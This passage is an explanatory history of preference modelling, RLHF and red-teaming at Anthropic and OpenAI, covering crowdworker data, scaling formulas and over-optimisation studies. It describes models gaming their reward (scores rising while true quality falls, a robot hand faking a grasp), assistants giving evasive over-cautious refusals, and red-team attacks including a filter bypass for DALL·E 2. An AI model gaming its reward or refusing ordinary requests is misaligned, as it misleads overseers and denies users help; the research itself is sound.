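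Anthropic's first attempt at measuring human preferences lacked most of the precautions that OpenAI's summarising team had taken with its labellers a year earlier.

### When preferences beat imitation

Collecting comparisons is expensive, so it matters whether a model learns more from them than from good examples. Stiennon and colleagues had found in 2020 that models learning to summarize did. Askell and colleagues compared the two approaches on nine datasets, using models of different sizes.

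One model trained only to imitate the better response in each pair. A preference model trained on both responses, with the loss that OpenAI had used since 2017. In testing, the imitation model chose the response to whose words it assigned a higher probability, and the preference model chose the one it scored higher.

Whether preference models beat imitation depended on the kind of task. On the six data sets with only two possible labels, such as whether a program works or whether an act is morally acceptable, preference models did little better than imitation. They did much better on the three sets where responses lie on a scale from worse to better, and their lead tended to grow with model size. These three were OpenAI's published summary comparisons, HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an event) and a set of scenarios to rank by how pleasant they are.

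The team thought the reason was fairly intuitive. A model trained to imitate ranked examples must either use only the best ones, which leaves little data, or also learn to copy mediocre ones. A preference model can also learn from the bad examples, because it learns what makes them worse.

The programming test was the most thorough. The researchers took about 500,000 Python functions and their tests from public code, removed the code inside each function and had their models rewrite it several times. They ran the tests to see which versions worked, then trained one model to imitate the working versions and another to tell them from the broken ones. The two models did about equally well at choosing the best of many new attempts.

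This seemed to disagree with a recent report by Cobbe and others at OpenAI, who found that a model trained to check solutions to mathematics problems benefited more from extra data than one trained to imitate solutions. Askell and colleagues suggested that the difference came from the amount of data. OpenAI's researchers had thousands of problems, while Anthropic's models had already been trained on millions of Python files and were therefore very good at imitation. Both groups were probably right about their own cases.

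The division between the kinds of task is less firm than it looks from the results. The researchers sorted the tasks themselves, and some could have gone either way. A HellaSwag question has one answer that counts as correct, but they called it ranked because that answer is merely the most sensible. Only three sets were ranked, so moving one would change the comparison.

### Learning from upvotes

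Anthropic had no large stock of paid comparisons for training a preference model, so the team also used the many judgements people make of one another's writing online. They trained the model in three stages: ordinary pretraining on text, a second round on these public judgements, which they called preference model pretraining, and a final round on a small set of comparisons made for the task.

The public data came from three places:

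- Stack Exchange provided 5.8 million pairs of answers to the same question. The team scored each answer by the logarithm of its upvotes and added a point if the person who asked had accepted it. An accepted answer with seven upvotes scored 4, for example, and an unaccepted one with a single upvote scored 1.
- Reddit provided 1.1 million pairs of discussions that differed only in the last comment, with the more popular comment as the better one.
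- Wikipedia provided 1.4 million pairs from edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the repaired text as the better one.

The team left out a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, because one of their tests of moral judgement used material from it.

They then trained the prepared models on 500 or 5,000 pairs from summaries, HellaSwag and the moral tests, and compared them with models that had skipped the second round. With 500 pairs, preparation clearly helped models of more than about a billion weights and did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. It helped even when the public data had no obvious connection to the task. For instance, a model that had learned from Stack Exchange answers needed fewer examples to learn what people like in a summary.

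Preparing a preference model worked better when the researchers turned each pair of texts into two questions, asking separately whether each text was good or bad, than when they used rankings. Averaged over the tests, this raised accuracy by a further 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The result surprised some of the researchers, because a preference model is meant to learn a ranking.

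The team suspected that a detailed ranking is hard for a model to unlearn when a new task ranks things differently, and they tested this with an artificial example. They put 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order and first trained models on increasingly shuffled versions of it. After enough shuffling, this first round of training was worse than none. Training on yes-or-no labels for whether a symbol came from the top or bottom half worked about as well as training on a moderately shuffled order. Such labels are therefore a safe choice when nobody knows how closely the public data will match the final task.

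The preparation also failed unless the model kept learning to predict text at the same time. A model trained only to score did better with very few pairs but eventually fell behind one that had skipped the preparation. The researchers guessed that it was learning shallow clues, such as length or how often certain words appear.

Preference model pretraining helped with a shortage of human preference labels that was especially acute at Anthropic. The company had few people who had managed labellers but could train large models easily, so it had good reason to look for a substitute that used computing and free data.

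### What the founders had carried over

Both preference modelling and scaling-law practice moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, since Amodei, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish had worked on one or both at OpenAI, but they moved in different ways. Everything the paper takes from OpenAI's preference work was public: the loss, the paired choices and the summary comparisons, which anyone could download. A team that had never met the founders could have started from the same place, and most of the experiments were run by people who had not written any of OpenAI's preference work.

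In nearly every experiment, Kaplan and his colleagues compared models across a series of sizes, a habit that came from the founders' earlier work. Earlier scaling studies had measured how well models predict text. Kaplan and his colleagues measured toxicity, the alignment tax, people's preferences and the value of free training data in the same way. They also used preference models partly to forecast how well reinforcement learning would work. They reasoned that a model that cannot learn to recognise good responses will also struggle to learn to produce them, so the preference models' trend across sizes gives an early idea of the results. Because they tracked these trends, they noticed that their largest preference model did worse on the public data than expected. They listed possible causes, including poor settings and too little data, but did not find out which was right.

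There are good reasons not to give the founders too much credit. OpenAI's summarising team had already trained preference models of seven sizes in 2020, so scaling studies of a safety method were not new. Outsiders were doing scaling studies too. The formulas had been in print since January 2020, and Jones published scaling laws for board games in 2021. Training a 52-billion-weight model within a year does not prove that the founders had secret skills, because AI21 Labs, Microsoft and Nvidia all finished larger models in 2021. All three companies were older than Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia were far richer, but AI21 Labs was not.

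Anthropic had the people to train seven models in its first year, and it stood out by using them to study how a prompt changes a model's behavior. That choice could not have come from a published paper, and colleagues who stayed at OpenAI could not easily have made it while the company was selling GPT-3. The most distinctive thing the founders brought with them was therefore their practice of studying scaling laws, which they applied to safety methods and were free to make the company's main work. This is an interpretation based on the design and contributor list of a single paper.

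People at the two companies also continued to share knowledge. The team thanked Jan Leike and Jeff Wu of OpenAI for comments on the draft, and Paul Christiano for discussions. Anthropic had not yet published any work on reinforcement learning with its preference models. For that, it would need people who could reliably tell a good response from a slightly better one.

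## An assistant trained on weekly human feedback, 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) described how Anthropic had used people's judgements to train an assistant that would take any text-based request. The company had recruited these people through two websites for freelance and casual work. The models were for research and not yet a product.

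Of the paper's 31 authors, only Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had co-written any of OpenAI's three main papers on preference training. Amodei led the effort to build and test the reinforcement learning system. Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse wrote its software, including their own version of PPO, and Yuntao Bai ran most of the experiments. Anthropic had the published formulas and skilled engineers, but few people who had run this kind of training before. The team admitted that it did not have "much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models" and that some runs had become unstable.

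### The crowdworkers

The team began with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who held its "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them soon produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and kept those who wrote well and on varied subjects, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They added workers from Upwork, a freelancing website, until they had a regular group of about 30. They talked to this group daily in a chat room, announcing tasks and discussing difficult cases. A larger group from Mechanical Turk mostly did red-teaming.

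OpenAI's summarising team had trained its labellers and dropped those who disagreed with the researchers too often, but Anthropic did neither. When Anthropic's researchers later checked about 320 of the workers' choices, they agreed with about 63% of them, compared with 77% in OpenAI's project and the 50% expected from guessing. They had tried asking workers to review one another, but the workers who raised difficult subjects got the lowest agreement scores because the responses to their questions were harder to judge.

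### From a conversation to a comparison

On the labelling website, workers again chose the more helpful and honest of two responses to each message they typed. They also marked how strongly they preferred it, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. The researchers threw out the weakest preferences and counted the others equally. Late in the project, Upwork workers could also rewrite a response, and the team saved the original and the rewrite as a pair.

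Red-teaming used nearly the same page, but workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. This let them push the model as far as they could, which suited a separate red-teaming study that Anthropic was preparing. Red-teaming conversations therefore tended to get worse as they went on, while helpful conversations tended to improve.

| Model that answered the workers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
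|---|---|---|
| 52-billion-weight model with the 14-conversation prompt distilled into it | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, showing the best of several responses (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

In the second row, an early preference model picked the best response before the worker saw it, a method called rejection sampling or best-of-n.

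### Training the preference models and the assistant

The team trained preference models of the same seven sizes and in the same three stages as before, ending with one pass over the workers' comparisons. For models that learned only from helpfulness comparisons, a simple formula roughly fits the share of choices they predicted correctly:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × ln(P / 10^11) + 0.015 × ln(D / 80,000)

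A 52-billion-weight model trained on 80,000 comparisons reaches about 71.5% accuracy. Doubling the comparisons adds about one percentage point, and doubling the model adds half a point. OpenAI's summarising team had found almost the same gain from doubling the data, 1.1 points, but a larger gain from doubling the model, 1.8 points. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and model sizes differ. Anthropic excelled at training large models, but its figures were a good reason to spend money on labelling.

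Reinforcement learning started from the model with the distilled prompt. The team took 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations and had a large language model write 369,000 more after showing it about ten good examples. The assistant wrote one response to each prompt, and PPO used the preference model's score as the reward. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was 0.001 per unit of KL divergence, compared with 0.05 in OpenAI's final run with its smaller model. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the score by less than 0.1, and the researchers thought they might not need it.

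### The weekly cycle

If workers have compared only a mediocre assistant's responses, the preference model is trained on few good ones and learns little about how to tell a good response from an excellent one. Reinforcement learning then pushes the new assistant towards high scores, where the preference model is least reliable.

The team dealt with this by giving the workers its best assistant, so their new comparisons came from the upper end of the range. The team mixed these with the old comparisons, trained new preference models, used those to train new assistants and put the assistants on the website. It repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. Bai and colleagues called the method online training, though they trained a new model in each round instead of updating the old one. Because reinforcement learning also makes a model's responses more alike, they kept several versions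 on the website at once to get more varied data.

The idea was partly OpenAI's. The Pong failure had suggested it in 2017, and the summarising team had retrained between large batches of comparisons. Anthropic retrained more often than the summarising team but avoided the continuous collection that had caused problems for Ziegler's team.

The data improved. The last preference model, trained on all the data, gave the highest scores to responses from the weekly assistants and the lowest to those from the first model. It was also less accurate on the later comparisons, predicting 74% of workers' choices for the first model, 70% for the best-of-n responses and 67% for the weekly assistants.

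Workers clearly preferred the weekly assistants to one trained on the earlier data alone, but the weekly assistants were trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. For a fairer test, the team trained two assistants with identical settings, one on the 44,000 comparisons from the first model and the other on the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Workers clearly preferred the second. This is good evidence that the quality of the data mattered, though the researchers noted that the workers had probably become better at the job, which may explain some of the gain.

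### The recipe beside OpenAI's

| Step | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Bai and colleagues, 2022 | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a choice | Bradley–Terry loss on pairs | The same | Inherited |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO, with the score as reward | The same | Inherited |
| Task | Summaries, mostly of Reddit posts | Any text-based request, in conversation | Changed |
| Largest model | 6.7 billion weights | 52 billion weights | Changed |
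| Starting point for PPO | Model fine-tuned on people's summaries | Model with a distilled prompt | Changed |
| Comparisons | 64,832 | About 162,000 | Changed |
| Choosing labellers | Paid training, agreement with researchers | Reading their conversations | Changed |
| KL penalty | 0.05 in the final smaller run | 0.001 | Changed |
| New feedback | Large batches | Roughly weekly | Changed |
| Public upvotes and edits as preparation | None | 8.3 million pairs | New |
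| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 44,000 | New |
| Prompts written by a model | None | 369,000 | New |

Everything in the inherited rows had been published by 2020, and most of the new steps replaced human work with computing or free data. OpenAI was moving in the same direction and had published a paper on following instructions, by Ouyang and colleagues, a month earlier. By Anthropic's account, Ouyang and colleagues kept a stage of imitating human-written responses, used preference models of no more than 6 billion weights and did not train for harmlessness. The founders therefore did not have to leave OpenAI for preference training to be extended from summaries to general requests.

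### What the training did to the models' abilities

The researchers wanted to know whether preference training made models less capable, a loss called an alignment tax. They tested models of every size on six public sets of questions about general knowledge, science, common sense and story completion. Without worked examples in the prompt, the two largest models did better after the training on every set except TriviaQA. With worked examples, they did about as well as before the training. Models with fewer than about 10 billion weights did worse after the training, in some cases much worse.

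Someone who studied only small models would have concluded that making a model safer makes it less capable. The result supports the founders' argument that safety research needs large models. But the workers had talked almost entirely to 52-billion-weight models, so the preference models were trained on little text like that written by small models. This mismatch may have caused some of the small models' loss of capability, and the threshold of 10 billion weights may not hold for other data.

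The team also applied preference training to models it had already fine-tuned on Python code. The workers' conversations contained hardly any programming, yet the large models solved more programming problems after this training. The gains were modest, and a written prompt improved the 52-billion-weight model slightly more. Large preference models also learned from both OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's own comparisons without getting worse at either.

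To compare the assistant with people, the researchers hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant. Workers preferred the final assistant's responses to the writers' about 56% of the time. The researchers advised caution because many of the writers' questions were easy, and they could have thought of harder ones on which people would win.

### Helpful against harmless

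A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which response workers found less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness comparisons did as badly at predicting which response they found more helpful. In a red-teaming conversation, the response that does what the user asks is usually the harmful one, so a model that has learned to reward compliance usually picks the wrong response.

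Preference models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned both, and larger models did so more easily. When the team gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest preference model and by 1.5% in the largest. The two goals still conflicted. Workers judging only helpfulness preferred assistants trained only to be helpful, but those assistants were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour.

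Early in the project, many assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Refusing earned very high harmlessness scores and is easy to learn, since the assistant only has to recognise a risky request. Being helpful is harder, so training had overemphasised harmlessness and left the assistant not helpful enough.

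The way the team had collected its data made the assistant more evasive. Workers had always continued the conversation from the more harmful response, so after the first exchange the preference model's training data contained many bad responses and few skilful ones. The researchers wanted an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, though the final assistant still avoided some sensitive questions. They planned to ask workers to choose the best response in future. At the end of 2022, Anthropic tried Constitutional AI, in which a model judges harmlessness by written principles, partly to make refusals less evasive.

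A separate filter can also handle some refusals. Stanislav Fort measured how much the 52-billion-weight model's internal activity on a new prompt differed from its activity on ordinary helpfulness prompts. With no harmful examples to learn from, this method rated a random harmful prompt as more unusual than a random helpful one about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, the figure was about 94% for a large model.

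### Testing whether the score could be trusted

Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by splitting their comparisons in half and training separate preference models on each half. They trained assistants to score well on one preference model and used the other only to check the results. The two models' scores were close at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model used for training began to give higher scores than the other. Larger preference models were more robust to this than small ones. The test can miss mistakes because both models learned from the same workers and may make the same errors.

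Human comparisons are a stricter test. When workers compared versions of the weekly assistant from different points in its training, they found that it had improved a great deal, but by less than the preference model predicted. Much of the gap arose because the preference model's predictions did not carry over fully from the training conversations to the workers' tests. In training, the assistant added one response to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the tests the competing models wrote every response.

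### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

For much of each training run, the preference model's score rose in a nearly straight line when the team plotted it against the square root of the KL divergence between the assistant and its starting model:

gain in score ≈ s × √D

Here D is the divergence and s is the slope of the line. The researchers suggested that small changes in a model's probabilities raise the score roughly in proportion to their size, because nobody has yet optimised the starting model for that score, while the divergence grows with the square of the change. For example, if a model gives each of two words a probability of 50%, a shift to 55% and 45% produces a divergence of 0.005, and a shift to 60% and 40%, twice as large, produces 0.020. The score therefore grows with the square root of the divergence.

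If the slope were 0.5, a value chosen for easy arithmetic, a divergence of 4 from the original model would raise the score by 1, and people should prefer the trained assistant's response to the original model's about 73% of the time. A divergence of 16 would raise the score by 2, for a preference rate of 88%, and a divergence of 36 would raise it by 3, for a rate of 95%. Each additional point requires a larger increase in divergence than the one before.

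The same relation predicts the effect of a penalty on divergence. If the penalty subtracts β for each unit of divergence, the total reward is s√D − βD, which is greatest when √D = s/(2β). With a slope s of 0.5 and OpenAI's β of 0.05, training should settle at a divergence of 25. With Anthropic's β of 0.001, it would settle at 62,500, far more than its runs reached, so the penalty hardly mattered.

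OpenAI's earlier figures allow a rough check of this formula, which predicts that the final divergence grows as 1/β² if the slope stays the same and training runs long enough. Stiennon and colleagues, working two years before anyone at Anthropic fitted the line, reached a divergence of 3.8 with β at 0.10. From that, the formula predicts 7.8 at 0.07 and 15 at 0.05, while their runs reached 9.4 and 19. The predictions are about a fifth too low, but they grow at about the right rate as β falls.

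The researchers hoped to use the relation for forecasting, much as Kaplan's team had used scaling laws. The lines for assistants of different sizes looked roughly parallel, so one could predict a large model's scores from its starting score and the slope for a small model, which takes less computation to measure. They also wondered whether training only brings out behaviour the model already has along the straight part of the line, and whether new skills begin where it bends. They presented both ideas as conjecture.

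### Over-optimisation after 2021

The straight line shows the preference model's score for the assistant, which is not the same as the assistant's quality. Six months later, researchers at OpenAI measured both. Asking people thousands of times would have been too expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a preference model with 6 billion weights in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised assistants against the smaller models, and then scored the assistants with the gold model.

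The smaller models' scores eventually rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence, as at Anthropic. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, two formulas fit the gold score:

reinforcement learning: G = d × (α − β × ln d)

best-of-n: G = d × (α − β × d)

In these formulas α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β, which is unrelated to the penalty, sets how quickly the preference model's mistakes take over. Under reinforcement learning the gold score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting value where ln d = α/β. At the second point d is about 2.7 times as large as at the peak, and the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. An assistant can thus lose everything it gained from training while the preference model's score, which its developers are watching, keeps rising.

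Larger preference models had smaller values of β, so they were harder to exploit, which agrees with Anthropic's test on split data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than chance. A penalty on the divergence had the same effect as stopping early and gave no measurable improvement in quality, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. They also fitted the best-of-n formula to experiments that chose among up to 1,000 responses, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

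Their formula also gives a reason why the weekly cycle should work. If developers cover the same distance d in k rounds and train a new preference model for each, the final gold score is β × d × ln k higher than with one round. The peak is k times as high and k times as far from the starting model, so in theory five rounds would let training go five times as far before quality began to fall. This assumes that every new preference model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds, and they did not test it. Anthropic's controlled comparison shows that fresh data helps, but doesn't show that it helps this much.

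Later researchers asked whether over-optimisation would disappear without a separate preference model. Direct alignment algorithms train the language model on the comparisons themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula as in reinforcement learning, which had half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. Smaller models, and models that had moved less from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as response length. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

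These formulas did not explicitly include the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They derived an upper limit on performance and proved that their procedure can reach it. They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on labels from a preference model with 70 billion weights. Their scaling law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and held when they changed the model size, the noise in the labels or the method of optimisation. A developer could use such a law to decide whether more comparisons or a stricter limit on training would help more, though others have yet to test it widely.

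### Depending on the workers' judgement

All three studies used a model in place of people. They measured how far an assistant can exploit the gap between a preference model and the labels it learned from, but did not measure any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues listed this as their main limitation, since labellers may choose responses that only appear to do what they intended. They cited as an example a robotic hand from OpenAI's 2017 work that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

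Anthropic told workers in its instructions that lying isn't helpful, but the team did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. On Anthropic's own test of helpful, honest and harmless responses, the best preference model was correct 86% of the time, but its most confident mistakes were all about honesty. In the worst one, a user asked how American presidential elections work, and the model scored a fluent, subtly wrong explanation much higher than an admission of not knowing. Bai and colleagues concluded that people stop penalising errors that are subtle enough, and that human feedback is probably not the best way to make a model honest.

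The workers were also few and not very varied. A few dozen people made most of the comparisons, and of the 115 workers in the larger group who answered a survey, 94 were white and 74 had a degree. The researchers had deliberately let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and they did not think that private companies should settle such questions alone. They proposed that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise collect preference data for everyone to use. In the meantime, they published their helpfulness comparisons and promised to release the harmlessness ones, so that other laboratories could use them to train assistants.

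## Red-teaming, from release studies to release decisions, 2019 to 2026

The harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's preference training came from people who were trying to make its models misbehave. This practice, red-teaming, is much older than language models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts that by the 1960s the American military used the term for staff who played the Soviet Union against a "blue team". Computer-security specialists later used it for people who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic's founders could therefore have learned the practice from many people besides their colleagues at OpenAI. Some of the founders had worked there on the related question of whether a model was safe to release.

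### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. OpenAI worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

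Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues called this a staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI could study how people used each version before deciding about the next, and the public had time to learn to distrust some of what it read. The researchers monitored online forums where people plan disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone on those forums had done so. The talk had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The researchers could not observe governments and sophisticated criminals this way, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

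OpenAI also gave four outside institutions early access for research. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect the model's writing.

Holding a model back works only while nobody else can build a similar one. Students at two universities reproduced GPT-2 during its nine-month staged release, and one group published its copy, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy no longer offered much protection once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions. Staged release can also fail through a leak. Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a website before releasing the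 weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Another weakness is that the developer chooses who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose instead, because testers might soften their findings for fear of losing access.

The study lists its 15 authors in order of contribution. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who were third and fourth, both moved to Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who was second, stayed at OpenAI and was its head of policy research in 2022.

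### Bias tests and a recommendation

The GPT-3 paper continued this work in 2020. Clark led its analysis of ethical impacts. For the part on bias, Sandhini Agarwal and her colleagues gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and recorded which words it was likely to produce next. For 83% of 388 occupations, a male word was more likely than a female one. Words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often in the model's text about Islam than in its text about other religions.

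Ariel Herbert-Voss studied possible misuse and found no successful use of language models by the less skilled groups on the forums. Brown and colleagues reasoned that if a bot writes nonsense even 1% of the time, someone still has to check its posts, which limits how many it can send. They expected researchers to build more reliable models eventually, and malicious groups to take more interest in them.

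The researchers fixed the prompts for these tests in advance, whereas a red team changes its approach when an attempt fails. The paper's contributor list credits Gretchen Krueger with red-teaming the paper's policy sections, not the model.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed ten ways for developers to back up claims about their AI systems. One was to run red-team exercises and share the methods, because developers often fail to foresee how a system will go wrong and few of them know how attackers think. They also suggested a community of red-teamers from different organisations, which would spread the cost and help smaller companies, but warned that its members might all test in the same way and create a false sense of security.

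Clark and Askell were 24th and 31st of the report's 59 authors, who were listed roughly in order of contribution, so they did not lead it. The recommendation was public and seems to have spread. The report defined a red-team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by dedicated teams who think like attackers. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" and also mentioned dedicated teams. The wording is so close that the order's drafters probably drew on the 2020 report or on something derived from it.

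By the end of 2020, OpenAI had studied misuse, measured bias and helped to recommend red-teaming, but its publications from that period do not describe a campaign in which people tried to break a language model. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, still listed running larger sets of bias tests before deployment among ideas for the future.

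### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Anthropic ran such a campaign between November 2021 and June 2022, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 324 American crowdworkers, almost all through Mechanical Turk, to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and try to make it say something harmful. They gave the workers a short list of example topics but let them choose their own, and did not tell them which model they were talking to.

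There were 12 models, made by applying four treatments to language models of three sizes. The table gives the number of attacks on each.

| Type of model | How it worked | 2.7 billion weights | 13 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One example conversation, to make it act as an assistant | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | The 14 conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
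| Best of 16 | A preference model picked the two least harmful of 16 responses | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning against the same preference model | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received far more attacks than the others because the preference model learned about harm from those attacks. Workers saw two responses to each message, so every attack had two chances to succeed at each step.

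Ganguli and colleagues scored an attack in two ways. The worker rated its success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation, and the ratings indicated that about 35% of attacks had succeeded. The preference model also scored each of the assistant's responses, with lower scores for more harmful ones, and the conversation received the lowest of them:

score of the conversation = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

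Here r₁ is the score of the first response and n is the number of responses. If four responses scored 1.2, 0.4, −2.1 and 0.3, the conversation would score −2.1. The researchers chose the minimum because one very harmful response matters even if the others are harmless, though using the average hardly changed their results.

### Which models were harder to attack

The main result was that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no clear trend. Askell and colleagues had already found that larger models lose less ability when developers make them safer, so safety researchers now had another reason to want large models.

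But the trend appeared only in the preference model's scores. The workers' ratings showed no clear change with size for any type of model. The preference model is also a poor judge of the RLHF models, because they were trained to get high scores from it. Gao's experiments at OpenAI later showed that such scores can keep rising while quality falls. The workers' ratings are subjective, and the two measures agreed only loosely. The evidence that larger RLHF models were safer is therefore weaker than the study's summary suggests.

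At every model size, choosing the best of 16 responses made the model hardest to attack. Ganguli and colleagues thought many of the chosen responses were harmless because they were evasive. The largest RLHF model did equally well on the preference model's score. Both methods still left some very harmful responses.

The prompted models were about as easy to attack as the plain ones, which surprised the researchers. In 2021 the same prompt had greatly reduced toxic text from the larger models in an automatic test that used fixed sentence openings. The researchers suggested that fixed openings are less adversarial than a person who keeps trying. If so, a developer who relied on the automatic test would have greatly overestimated the prompt as a safeguard.

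The workers differed greatly in skill, and about 50 of them made some 80% of the attacks. To check whether this had distorted the comparison, the researchers fitted a statistical model that accounted for each worker's ability, the harmfulness of the worker's goal and the website the worker came from, and the main results held.

### What counted as a success

The researchers then picked 1,000 of the conversations at random, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model, and had three people from a group of reviewers rate each one. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

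κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often raters agreed and Pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the five-point scale, κ was 0.32 among a conversation's three reviewers and its original attacker. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If two reviewers would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.55 means that they agreed about 78% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues called this agreement poor to fair.

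The attacks also covered some harms much better than others. Discrimination and hate speech were the most common topics reviewers labelled. Attempts to get help with lying or cheating were less common but succeeded more often, perhaps because such harm is subtler. No worker asked for malicious code, though the models had learned some Python. The researchers did not know which workers had expertise in weapons or drugs, so nobody could be sure whether the models' answers on those topics were dangerous. When Anthropic's own staff attacked the models informally, they found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the data.

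The work exposed people to unpleasant material, so the researchers consulted professional content moderators, let reviewers preview and skip conversations, and paid them by the hour so that nobody had to rush. Reviewers reported little distress in 49 survey responses, but these came from only 15 people who had chosen to answer, so they are weak evidence of how a larger group would feel.

### Publishing the attacks

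Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks in August 2022. It had paid the workers at least $60,000, and the researchers estimated that the full cost, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times as much, so few other groups could have collected the same data. The researchers saw clear risks that somebody could use the conversations to train a harmful model, as an independent developer had recently done with posts from an extremist forum, and that journalists could quote the worst responses. They filtered out what looked like personal information and did not release the preference model.

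They had consulted academics and people at three other companies, most of whom favoured publication, but they still felt that they had decided "in a vacuum". They wanted a neutral forum where developers could agree on who should attack models, what counts as success and what to publish.

Deep Ganguli and Liane Lovitt led the study. Neither is an author of OpenAI's GPT-2 release study, the GPT-3 paper or the 2020 recommendation. Clark, Askell and Ben Mann helped design and run the experiments, and Clark also worked on the proposals for shared standards. The researchers took the idea of having crowdworkers attack a chatbot from earlier academic work, including a public dataset of about 5,000 conversations.

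Anthropic's red-teaming therefore came only partly from OpenAI. Clark and Askell brought experience judging a model's risks and a belief that developers should share what they find. Anthropic developed the procedure itself, drawing on published research.

### OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI began inviting outsiders to attack its models at about the same time. In February 2022 it asked 23 external researchers to look for faults in DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from text, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. They found a type of request that got past the filter for sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release. It then gave access to a small group of trusted users and, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, opened the model more widely in July. This was another staged release, but OpenAI added users in stages and did not release the weights.

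In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) wrote that OpenAI had used outside testers for its frontier models ever since. They traced the practice to the company's risk assessments for GPT-3 and Codex. Agarwal had done the bias analysis for GPT-3 and stayed at OpenAI.

OpenAI chose testers for their expertise, while Anthropic's study had used whoever accepted the task. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL·E 3, it looked for people with experience of misinformation and bias in images. Testers of GPT-4o, which can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked.

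The results of red-teaming depend on which version of a model the testers get. An early version without safeguards shows what the model could do in the worst case, but it can be awkward to use, and its faults may disappear before launch. The finished product shows what users will encounter, but by then they are already using it. Ahmad and colleagues recommended choosing the version according to what the testers want to learn.

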